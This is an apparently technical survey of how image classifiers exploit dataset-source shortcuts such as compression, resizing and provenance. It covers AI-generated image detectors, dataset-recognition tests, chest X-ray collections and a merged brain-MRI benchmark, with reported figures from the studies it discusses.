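An auditor who doesn't know which trace to look for can remove the object and test whether a network still predicts the label. Maguolo and Nanni did something similar when they blacked out the lungs in X-rays. The auditor can also use only a small patch of blank background from each image. If a network trained on these patches predicts the label better than chance, the images contain information about the label that doesn't come from the object.

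*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition datasets that used this test. Networks beat chance on every dataset, although a person could see nothing meaningful in the patches. The effect was stronger in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-20, than in those gathered from the web, such as ImageNet. A studio photographer may take all the pictures of one object in a single session, so small changes in lighting or camera noise between sessions could identify the object.

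Erukude used patches of 20 by 20 pixels in his own tests on six datasets, including photographs, faces and CT scans. He left out one class of fruit pictures because someone had replaced their backgrounds with white. A network could have recognised that class from the background alone.

Many images have no blank background, and an object's surroundings may be real evidence of what it is. Water, for example, makes a boat more likely. Erukude proposes two alternatives for such images. One cuts the whole image into tiles and shuffles them, which destroys the shapes of objects. The other applies a median filter, which smooths out fine noise, or mathematical transforms such as the Fourier transform. It then compares how well networks classify the results. He reports that the transforms can distinguish useful context from background noise.

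Shuffled tiles are harder to interpret than blank patches. A tile from a photograph of a zebra still shows stripes, so a network could classify shuffled images correctly without relying on a spurious correlation. Pneumonia can likewise change the texture of a small area of lung. The blank-patch test is more convincing, but it can only detect traces that appear in the background, and it can't distinguish traces of the source from other differences between the classes.

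### Holding out whole sources

Once an audit has identified the source as a risk, a developer can train a network on all sources but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. This tests whether the network works on images from a new source, although it is no longer an audit before training. *FedDAG* (2025) reports such results for ISIC 2019. The table shows the AUC for its baseline, a network that the sources train jointly without exchanging images. The image counts come from *FLamby* (2022), which divided the dataset into six sources.

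| Source held out | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax HD | 3,954 | 0.956 |
| Vienna, Heine Dermaphot | 439 | 0.954 |
| Vienna, DermLite FOTO | 3,363 | 0.907 |
| Queensland | 2,259 | 0.737 |
| New York | 819 | 0.736 |
| Barcelona | 12,413 | 0.705 |

The three highest scores all come from Vienna, where one university department used three imaging systems. When a developer holds out one system, the training set still contains images from the other two, which come from the same department and probably from similar patients. *Learning to Refer* warns that the six sources are not six independent hospitals. The average AUC of 0.833 is therefore too optimistic as an estimate for a new hospital. The average for the three sources outside Vienna is 0.726. A fairer test for Vienna would hold out all three systems together.

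The low scores on Barcelona's images don't prove that the network used a shortcut. Holding out Barcelona removes more than half of the images, leaving the network much less to learn from, and Barcelona's collection includes lesions in hard-to-diagnose locations. To control for both, a developer could train another network on the same number of images, including some from Barcelona, and compare the two networks on the same Barcelona test images. Even then, the difference could come from shortcuts, ordinary domain shift or both.

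### What an audit can miss

An auditor can calculate utility and detectability only for attributes that someone recorded, and the records may be wrong. Selby and colleagues found that the field describing an X-ray series included the direction of view in only 56.5% of files. Of the entries that included it, 2.9% would have caused a side view to be mistaken for a frontal one.

Leaving out images with missing records can also distort the audit. *FLamby* dropped 2,084 images from ISIC 2019 because they lacked the necessary information. It kept all of HAM10000 and BCN20000, so the dropped images must all have come from MSK, which lost 72% of its images. An audit of the remaining data would reveal little about MSK, even though the full training set contains 2,903 MSK images.

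Both versions of the method also consider each attribute separately, so they can miss attributes that predict the label only in combination. Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of images, half from an old scanner and half from a new one. At A, 40% of the images from the new scanner and 10% of those from the old one show disease. At B, the figures are reversed. Prevalence is then 25% for each hospital and each scanner, so both attributes have a utility of zero. Together, hospital and scanner provide 0.09 bits of information about the label, as much as the hospital alone did in the original example.

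An auditor can combine two binary attributes into a single attribute with four values and audit that. But ten binary attributes form 45 pairs and have 1,024 possible combinations of values. Many of these combinations would contain few images or none, which makes it hard to distinguish real links from chance.

A network could benefit from an attribute with high utility and detectability, but it may not use it. To find out, a developer has to change the attribute and check whether the output changes. Selby and colleagues did this with networks that identify the direction of an X-ray. Networks trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, while those trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained it.

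## 2024 to 2026: detectors of AI-generated images trained on mismatched files

Detectors of AI-generated images are classifiers that label an image as real or generated. Their training sets usually combine photographs from existing collections with pictures from one or more image generators, so each class has its own source, as in the COVID-19 X-ray sets. In many of these datasets, a simple count of labels by source would reveal the problem. The photographs are mostly JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail, while the generated pictures are mostly PNG files, which keep every pixel unchanged.

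Source signatures are harder to avoid in detecting generated images than in ordinary object recognition. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) points out that a program that recognises cows should give the same answer however the image was compressed. But a generated image can look just like a photograph, so a detector has to rely on faint traces in the pixels, and compression and resizing can also leave or alter such traces. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) dates the problem to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that a dataset of doctored and untouched photographs used different JPEG settings for the two classes.

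### Compression and size in GenImage

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found a similar mismatch in all six detection datasets they compared. They studied one in detail, GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with about as many pictures from eight generators. Most of the photographs are JPEGs saved at quality 96 out of 100, and their sizes vary, often around 450 pixels on each side. The generated pictures are uncompressed squares of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels, depending on the generator.

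Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's pictures and test it on pictures from all eight. When Grommelt and colleagues did this with ResNet50, a standard network, it was almost perfect on the generator it had trained on but poor on many of the others. It tended to do better on generators whose pictures were similar in size to the ones it had trained on.

To test whether the detectors relied on compression, the researchers compressed the generated test pictures. Even at a quality of 95, the detectors began to label many of them as real. Compression could have caused this by destroying the generators' traces, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney pictures labelled 80% of these photographs as real. After compression, it labelled 95% of them as real at a quality of 95 and 100% at a quality of 60.

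Image size was also a cue, even though the network resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, because resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. After matching the compression of the two classes, the researchers tested detectors on photographs of different sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, while the one trained on Midjourney's 1,024-pixel pictures did worse on large ones. This difference suggests that small photographs are not simply harder to classify.

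Ricker and colleagues later isolated the effect of compression. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images generated by FLUX, changing only the compression. They then compressed the test images to varying degrees and measured the average change in the detectors' estimated probability that an image was generated.

| Compression in training | Change for photographs | Change for generated pictures |
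|---|---|---|
| Random, in both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Photographs only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated pictures only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

In the two detectors with mismatched training data, compression moved the scores of real and generated images in the same direction, which depended on which class the researchers had compressed in training. If compression only destroyed evidence, both classes' scores would move towards 0.5, and the two changes would roughly cancel. The usual robustness test compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy, so it gives similar results for the two detectors even though they make opposite mistakes.

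### Results after matching the files

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained their detectors using only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and generated images compressed to match. On test images compressed to quality 95, average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60, it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%, perhaps because strong compression also removes the traces that generators leave.

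For the three generators that make 512-pixel pictures, they also matched size by keeping only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer type of network. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when they trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, where the size shortcut had helped because both generators make 512-pixel pictures.

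These gains may understate the improvement because the researchers compressed the test pictures for the retrained detectors, but the original scores appear to come from uncompressed pictures, where the compression shortcut still worked.

The original detectors did surprisingly badly on new generators. All eight generators' pictures were uncompressed, so a detector that relied only on compression should have recognised them all. Grommelt and colleagues expected that matching the compression would make detectors transfer less well to new generators, but it helped slightly. They suggest that diffusion models, the most common type of generator in the dataset, reproduce JPEG marks if trained on JPEG photographs. The original detectors may have learned to distinguish real JPEG marks from one generator's version of them, which would help less with another generator.

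A common alternative is to compress training images at random. The researchers argue that this reduces the mismatch but does not remove it, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated pictures only once, and double compression leaves its own marks.

### Making each generated image from a real one

Matching the classes by selecting images leaves other differences between them. For example, GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on another collection, LAION, so a detector might learn to distinguish the two collections' styles. A developer can match the classes more closely by making each generated image from a photograph. If every photograph contributes one image to each class, its subject and camera can't predict the label, even if nobody recorded them, whereas matching patients in the hip-fracture study could control only recorded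 variables. This approach has no easy equivalent in medicine, because nobody can turn a healthy patient's X-ray into a real X-ray of disease.

Pairing photographs with generated images prevents a correlation between source and label only if the process adds nothing except traces of generation. Any side effect, such as a different file format, appears in every generated image and no photograph, so it predicts the label perfectly.

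In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) paired photographs with reconstructions made by an autoencoder, the part of a generator like Stable Diffusion that converts an image into a compact code and back. Each reconstruction has the same content and resolution as its photograph but carries traces of the decoding step. An earlier detector, trained on 256-pixel generated images and many larger photographs, had learned to associate shrinking with real images and enlarging with generated ones. A detector trained on the pairs was much less sensitive to resizing, which also leaves traces in web photo collections.

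### B-Free: regenerating the photograph

Guillaro and colleagues call their version B-Free. They started with 51,517 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 designed to repaint part of an image. When they marked no area for repainting, it regenerated the whole image with the same content. Unlike an autoencoder alone, this process includes the diffusion steps that a generator uses, so it leaves traces in broad patterns as well as fine detail.

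They then made variants in which the model replaced an object with another of the same or a different category. In some variants they restored the original background, so only the object was generated. This gave six generated images per photograph. During training they used equal numbers of real and generated images, applied blur and compression to both classes, and took large crops instead of resizing, because resizing can erase faint traces.

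The table shows average results on images from seven generators and three social networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated images.

| Generated training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated photographs | 0.947 | 81.4% |
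| Regenerated, with objects replaced | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Full B-Free method | 0.993 | 96.4% |

In B-Free's experiments, training on reconstructions of the real photographs instead of images generated from descriptions raised accuracy by 19 points but hardly changed the AUC. The detector trained on images generated from descriptions already ranked images well, but the fixed cut-off of 0.5 didn't suit its scores. Most of the remaining improvement came from replacing objects and adding other variations, so better matching explains only part of B-Free's gains.

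Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, note that B-Free does not match each generated image's format to its photograph's, so a detector could still learn a JPEG shortcut. Randomly compressing images in both classes should weaken this shortcut but may not remove it, for the reason Grommelt and colleagues give. Because B-Free replaces objects in some images, some pairs also differ in content. Guillaro and colleagues themselves expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work in a completely different way.

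### DDA: matching pixels and frequencies

Chen and colleagues found that even nearly identical pairs can differ in fine detail (high frequencies). JPEG compression removes much of this detail from photographs, and an autoencoder puts some back. An existing detector flagged 93% of autoencoder reconstructions as generated, but far fewer after the researchers removed some of the highest frequencies. They argue that the lost information alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

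Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), starts by reconstructing each COCO photograph with Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. It then splits both images into frequencies and replaces the reconstruction's high frequencies with the photograph's. Finally, it blends the pixels of the two images:

training image = r × photograph + (1 − r) × adjusted reconstruction

The program chooses r at random for each image, up to a set limit. The resulting image still counts as generated, but its traces of generation are fainter. According to *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), DDA also compresses each reconstruction at the same JPEG quality as the photograph it was made from.

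Chen and colleagues trained the same network on plain reconstructions and on DDA images. Balanced accuracy was higher with DDA on each of these test sets:

| Test set | Plain reconstructions | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, with generated pictures compressed | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| DRCT-2M | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Chameleon (images from the web) | 62.8% | 74.3% |

Some of this gain may come from harder training examples. The blending step forces a network to recognise fainter traces, and accuracy fell when the researchers left it out. Replacing the high frequencies could also remove genuine signs of generation along with the misleading difference in detail.

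### What reconstruction leaves uncontrolled

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* points out that making a reconstruction starts with encoding a real image, a step that ordinary generation lacks. A detector can learn the traces of this step, or of the particular model that made the reconstructions.

*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on one autoencoder's reconstructions work on generators that use that autoencoder but perform poorly on others. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared detectors trained on autoencoder reconstructions with detectors trained on images restored by SRGAN, a network that sharpens and enlarges low-quality images. Training on the reconstructions worked better for detecting images from diffusion models, while training on the SRGAN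 images worked better for detecting those from GANs, an older type of generator. Training on both did not reliably combine their strengths.

Chen and colleagues' own tests of DDA were more favourable. Average accuracy was 89% to 91% with most of the autoencoders they tried, but 80% with the one from Stable Diffusion 3.5. On a benchmark with 17 generators, they reported an average of 93.3%. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of the released detector on 16 of the same generators, where it scored 81.3%. For CycleGAN, the two results were 90.7% and 61.4%. The gap may not be due to Chen and colleagues compressing the generated test images, because DDA scored only 80.7% when Li, Yan and colleagues tested it on compressed images.

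### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Li, Yan and colleagues argue that detectors still overfit to unknown shortcuts after developers remove the known ones. They trained a large pretrained network on COCO photographs and autoencoder reconstructions of the same size. Guessing would give a training loss of 0.69, but the loss fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps, which they took as a sign that the network had found an easy shortcut.

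Their remedy adds small amounts of random noise to the network's internal description of each image during training. A second network learns what kind of noise to add, and the detector uses none after training. Average accuracy on five test collections rose from 88.3% to 94.8%, compared with 90.3% when using simple random noise.

This shows that the original detector had learned something that did not generalise well, but it doesn't show what. Noise can reduce many kinds of overfitting, and a network might also learn an autoencoder's genuine traces quickly. The researchers used plain reconstructions, so their training set probably still contained a known shortcut, the difference in high frequencies that Chen and colleagues had found.

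A wider comparison in the same study is stronger evidence that plain pairing is not enough. The researchers retrained eight other detectors on the same pairs and tested them on three collections of web images. Seven of the eight averaged between 52% and 62% accuracy. But the researchers' own network averaged about 87% without added noise, so accuracy depends on the network as well as the data.

### When compression is a real clue

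Compression history can arguably be useful evidence of where an image came from, and a detector that doesn't use it loses that information. Cameras often save JPEGs and many generators produce PNGs, so an image with no JPEG compression may well be more likely to be generated.

But this clue is easy to remove, because anyone can save a generated picture as a JPEG, and social networks often compress uploaded images. The clue can also lead to false accusations, as when the Midjourney-trained detector labelled a fifth of the uncompressed face photographs as generated. It is safer to read the format from the file and weigh it separately, so that an investigator can disregard it if someone may have re-saved the image.

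The objection is stronger when a generator imitates JPEG marks, because the generation process itself produces them. Compressing generated pictures to match photographs may hide these marks and deprive the detector of real evidence. Whether the compression is worthwhile depends on how well the marks survive later compression and whether other generators leave similar ones. Developers could check by testing compressed and uncompressed photographs separately, as Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) did in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*.

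Chen and colleagues found that some smartphone photographs contain traces like those in generated images, probably because the phones use AI to enhance them. A developer who matches the file formats and sizes of real and generated images still has to decide whether such photographs count as real.

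## 2024 to 2026: what a dataset-recognition test measures

Traces of compression and resizing also complicate the dataset-recognition test, which Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011 to show how much image collections differ. A network may be able to tell two collections apart because they contain different kinds of pictures, or only because their files were processed differently. Researchers disagree about which of these explains the high scores of modern networks.

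### The 2011 test on much larger collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three collections that developers use for general-purpose training. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp has about a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a standard network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. The network classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

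They then added three more collections and tested all 20 combinations of three from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% in 16 of the 20. A network could also distinguish ImageNet's validation images from ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to copy ImageNet's collection process exactly, with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

People found the task much harder. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning each classified 100 images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, and could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%.

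Memorisation can't explain the network's score, because the test images were new. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three artificial datasets, accuracy on new images stayed at 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The real collections must therefore differ in some consistent way.

### Evidence for differences in content

To test whether the network was just detecting traces of compression or colour processing, Liu and He corrupted the training and test images to disrupt such traces, then retrained it. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong colour changes, 78.1% after blurring and 75.1% after adding noise. It was 78.4% when they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They inferred that the network used more than low-level traces. But each corruption removes only some traces, so the remaining accuracy doesn't show what the network used instead.

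In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to isolate different kinds of information by converting the images from the same three collections into other forms and training a new classifier on each. They trained for less time, so accuracy on the original images was slightly lower.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
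| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Maps showing the type of object in each area | 69.8% |
| Written descriptions, one paragraph | 66.1% |
| Written descriptions, one sentence | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The written descriptions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content. An AI model wrote them from the images, and the classifier saw only the text, which can't preserve traces of resizing. The model might occasionally have described a picture as blurry, but that would hardly account for 66%. The descriptions also differ as expected from the collections' origins. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products and logos on plain backgrounds.

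The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues suggest that reconstruction may suppress low-level traces, so the small drop in accuracy is evidence that the classifier relies on content. But a blurred picture probably stays blurred after reconstruction, so the classifier could still be using blur to tell the datasets apart.

### Evidence for traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou start from an odd result in Liu and He's experiments. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy, whereas a common network such as ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters. Such a small network probably didn't beat people by understanding the pictures better. However, it need not have relied on resizing, since colour alone is fairly informative.

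The original images also differ in size. YFCC's sizes vary little, while DataComp's vary widely and include many small images. As with GenImage, traces of the original size survive resizing, because enlarged pictures look smoother than reduced ones. Liu and He had argued that a network couldn't use the size differences directly, because it received a 224-by-224-pixel crop of every image, but this doesn't rule out its using those traces.

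To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to recognise the collections, then ran them on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size most common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more common in CC, they assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. Size clearly affected the networks' classifications, but the textures look nothing like the training images, so the test doesn't show how much size matters when a photograph also contains people or buildings.

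The researchers next reduced every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, to weaken the traces of the original size. The networks' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but shrinking an image also removes detail that helps to show what is in it. Liu and He reduced their images further, to 64 pixels, and accuracy only fell to 78.4%, though they had a hundred times as many training images. Reducing images to 64 pixels should remove most of the difference in sharpness between small and large originals, so resizing alone probably can't explain their result.

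In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou reduced each image to 224 pixels, restored it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained on only this difference identified the source dataset correctly 88% to 89% of the time, more often than those trained on the images themselves. The researchers treat the difference as a record of resizing, but it also contains the fine detail lost in the reduction, including the edges of objects.

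The two studies also prepared their images differently. Liu and He shrank any image whose shorter side exceeded 500 pixels, then kept its proportions when resizing it for the test. Saleknia and Sabokrou appear to have resized every image directly to a square, which would reveal the original shape of wide photographs by distorting them. Size and shape may therefore have been more useful cues in Saleknia and Sabokrou's 2026 experiments than in the Liu and He experiments they criticise.

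### Clustering images without dataset labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that training a classifier to recognise datasets is the wrong way to compare their content, because the training rewards using any difference between them. They instead use DINOv2, which was trained without labels to produce similar features for different crops, sizes and colour versions of the same picture, so its features should mostly reflect content.

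They computed these features for each image, compressed them to 20 numbers and used a standard algorithm to divide the images into three clusters. The algorithm had no information about which collection each image came from. They then matched clusters to collections in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

Accuracy was 47% for YFCC, CC and DataComp, compared with 33% for guessing, and 31% for five collections, compared with 20% for guessing. The same procedure recovered the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 82% accuracy. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on CIFAR-10 but not on the web collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ in content much less than supervised tests suggest.

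That conclusion goes too far, because clustering finds the largest differences among images, which need not be the differences between datasets. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but one was photographed outdoors and the other indoors. An algorithm set to find two clusters might separate the dogs from the cats. Its clusters would then identify the collection with only 50% accuracy, even though the setting identifies it perfectly. The researchers tried two to ten clusters and found only a weak match with the datasets each time, but ten is very few for collections that cover most of the things people photograph.

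The features contain more information about the source than the clusters show. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features recognised the three collections with 66.9% accuracy, and fine-tuning the last part of the network raised this to 85.7%.

Some of that information comes from how the images were processed. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, then tried to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. Each copy showed the same scene as its original, so content could not be used to tell them apart.

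| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Clustering DINOv2 features | 50.0% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 95.4% |

Clustering ignored the processing, which is an advantage for comparing content but a serious weakness for finding shortcuts. If a developer had enlarged the images of only one class this way, clustering would not have revealed the problem, but an ordinary classifier could have used the enlargement to predict the label.

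### Camera and processing traces in pretrained networks

Before the controlled ImageNet experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, much of the same team studied which traces of image processing and acquisition survive in networks that developers use without further training. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 such networks. They trained a linear classifier to identify an image's compression, sharpening or resizing setting from a network's features. They chose the setting for each training image at random, so the picture's content couldn't reveal it.

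Networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, retained the most information about how images had been processed. Features from some of these networks identified the setting more than 80% of the time for compression (which had six settings), sharpening and resizing. Networks trained without labels, such as DINOv2, generally retained the least. The researchers suggest that this is because these networks' training heavily varies each image's colour, sharpness and framing. When they added similar variation to the training of a CLIP-style network, it retained much less information about processing.

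Nobody can assign cameras to existing photographs at random, and people may use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out the central 95% of each photograph and kept each photographer's pictures entirely in either the training set or the test set. Using any of the networks trained on images and text, a classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some networks more than 30%. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

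The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each network one photograph and had it search for the other. Some networks almost always found the right picture when the wrong ones came from the other type of camera. When the wrong ones came from the same type of camera as the query, success could fall below 85%, because the network sometimes matched the query to a different scene taken with a similar camera.

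Whether such traces did harm depended on how they were distributed. In one experiment, the researchers classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. Accuracy dropped sharply for some networks when a test image shared its processing with the wrong classes but not with its own. JPEG compression had the largest effect. When the researchers assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when they processed every image the same way. The harmful arrangement was extreme, since it required a separate training set for each test image, but the comparison isolates the effect of linking traces to labels.

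### Recognising the source of chest X-rays

When every image shows the same part of the body, content is a less obvious explanation for a model's ability to tell datasets apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, applied the recognition test to the four chest X-ray collections that Compton and colleagues had used: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They took 100,000 frontal images from each and saved them as JPEGs with the same compression and dimensions. They cropped the images to the lungs, covered the upper corners, where markers often appear, and standardised the brightness. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

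A ResNet50 still identified the source almost perfectly. The researchers repeated the test on altered images and measured performance by average F1 score, which would be about 25% for guessing.

| What the network received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Cropped X-rays | 99.3% |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0% |
| Cropped X-rays cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| Outlines of the organs and bones | 88.6% |
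| Cropped X-rays with all pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling the patches destroyed the shape of the chest but hardly affected the result. Shuffling every pixel left only the range of brightness, which was still informative. Dack and Dai conclude that the network mainly used brightness and texture. It scored 93.7% even on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, so it didn't need very fine texture.

The outlines contain no brightness or texture from the X-ray, yet they also revealed the source fairly well. Framing may be one reason, since the left lung filled 17% of the average PadChest image but only 12% of the average CheXpert image. Differences between patients or errors by the software that drew the outlines could also have contributed.

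These controls don't rule out traces of earlier compression and resizing, which can survive conversion to a common format and size. The researchers also mixed front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays, which hospitals take in different proportions.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) used only back-to-front images from the same four collections. They limited the data to five diseases and normal X-rays, and matched the names of the diagnoses across collections. Their network still recognised the source with near-perfect accuracy, so differences in beam direction aren't necessary for recognition. Disease can't explain the result either, because all four collections contain thousands of normal X-rays.

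### Consequences for pooling

Researchers disagree about what makes collections of web photographs different. Written descriptions show that the content differs, and the artificial textures show that networks also respond to size. These two kinds of clue overlap, so a network that already recognises a collection from its subjects gains little from also detecting resizing, and vice versa. The accuracies therefore can't be divided into a share for each.

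The distinction between scene content and resizing traces matters to someone choosing images to represent the visual world, because resizing traces don't show whether a collection has enough indoor scenes. But a developer who pools labelled images has to worry about both. If most of the positive images came from YFCC and most of the negative ones from DataComp, a classifier could use outdoor scenery, image sharpness or both to predict the label.

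Processing all files the same way may weaken a resizing trace, but it won't remove differences in content, such as product photographs in one source and street scenes in another. Balancing the labels within each source addresses both kinds of clue.

Even near-perfect recognition shows that the source is detectable, but the source may not predict the label. In Rafferty and Rajan's data, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) accounts for 23% of the diagnoses in CheXpert, 21% in MIMIC-CXR, 10% in NIH and 3% in PadChest. If each diagnosis counts as one image, a classifier that recognised the source perfectly and used no other information would have a pooled AUC of 0.67. If the four percentages were equal, its AUC would be 0.50.

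As with photographs, recognition accuracy poorly predicts how well a network will work on another collection. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on the NIH images alone. The networks' average AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.90 on PadChest but between 0.48 and 0.54 on CheXpert, even though the source classifier could distinguish all these collections almost perfectly.

Pooling can help even when the sources are easy to recognise. Liu and He trained networks, without labels, on each of their six web collections and on an equal mixture of all six, using the same total number of images each time. The mixture gave the lowest average error across the collections, 1.87 on their measure, against 1.91 for the best single collection. Because training used no labels, the networks had no source-label correlation to learn.

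A low recognition score is reassuring only if the test can detect differences between datasets as well as the classifier the developer intends to train. On the three web collections, people scored 45%, clustering 47%, a linear classifier on frozen features 67% and fully trained networks about 85%. A developer who plans to train a whole network should also run the recognition test with a fully trained network, on images processed exactly as they will be for training.

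## Collections built from other collections: duplicates, shared patients and lost provenance

A developer needs a record of where each image came from, known as its provenance, in order to balance a dataset by source, hold out a source or train a network to recognise sources. This record is often lost when someone merges several datasets and publishes the result as a new one, which then looks like a single source to the next developer who downloads it.

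Suppose someone publishes the 2,000 images from hospitals A and B as one dataset, without saying which hospital each image came from. A developer then adds 1,000 images from hospital C, where 25% show disease. Prevalence in the published dataset is also 25%, so a table of source against label shows no link. But 40% of A's images show disease, compared with 10% of B's. If the table listed all three hospitals, the source would provide 0.06 bits of information about the label. A network may still be able to tell A from B by contrast or compression, and so use a correlation that the developer's table doesn't show.

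### A brain-tumour dataset merged from three others

This has happened with a popular Kaggle collection of about 7,200 brain MRI images in four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. Its maker merged three earlier collections, one from the data-sharing site figshare and two from Kaggle, called SARTAJ and Br35H. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) audits the merged collection.

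A month later, Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, tried to trace each image by comparing it with the three original collections. Adding up the counts for the three tumour types gives this table:

| Closest original | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 2,120 | 0 |
| SARTAJ | 608 | 196 |
| Br35H | 183 | 1,620 |
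| No match | 2,489 | 0 |

Br35H supplied 89% of the images without a tumour but only 3% of those with one. Cramér's V between image source and tumour label is 0.88, compared with 0.35 for the two hospitals.

Both audits agree that the healthy images came mainly from Br35H, but the origin of the tumour images is less certain. Nearly half of the tumour images match none of the originals, and the audits disagree about how many images came from SARTAJ. Vangala and colleagues found 2,705 SARTAJ images in the merged collection, while Asare attributed only 804 to it.

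### Detecting tumours from file properties

Vangala and colleagues tested how well a classifier could detect tumours without access to the images. They trained a set of decision trees on the 5,600 official training images, using only file properties such as dimensions, size in bytes, colour format and JPEG settings. The trees separated tumour from no tumour in the 1,600 test images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best of nine neural networks scored 0.989, and the widely used ResNet-50 scored 0.967.

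Asare's counts suggest that the file properties predicted the label mostly by revealing which collection an image came from. A rule that labelled every Br35H image healthy and every other image a tumour would be right for 391 of the 400 healthy test images and 1,104 of the 1,200 tumour images, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.949.

As a control, Vangala and colleagues ran the same check on a collection of children's chest X-rays. When they trained and tested on different parts of the official training set, file properties separated the two classes with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, even higher than for the brain images. On the official test set, the score was 0.496, about the same as guessing. A network that had relied on traces of those properties would have done badly on that test, and its developer would have noticed. In the brain collection, file properties predict the label in both the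 training and test sets, so a network that relies on such traces can still score well on the official test.

### Whether the networks used the source

Vangala and colleagues conclude that this benchmark can't distinguish a network that recognises tumours from one that recognises the images' sources. That seems right for the task of separating tumour from no tumour. They also suggest that the networks actually relied on traces of how the images were acquired, but the evidence for this is weaker.

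The researchers acknowledge that the networks never see a file's properties, so the networks can identify the source only from traces in the resized images. Adding simple brightness statistics raised the file-property score to 0.966, so the original score isn't an upper bound on the help a network could get from such non-anatomical clues, although the researchers call it one.

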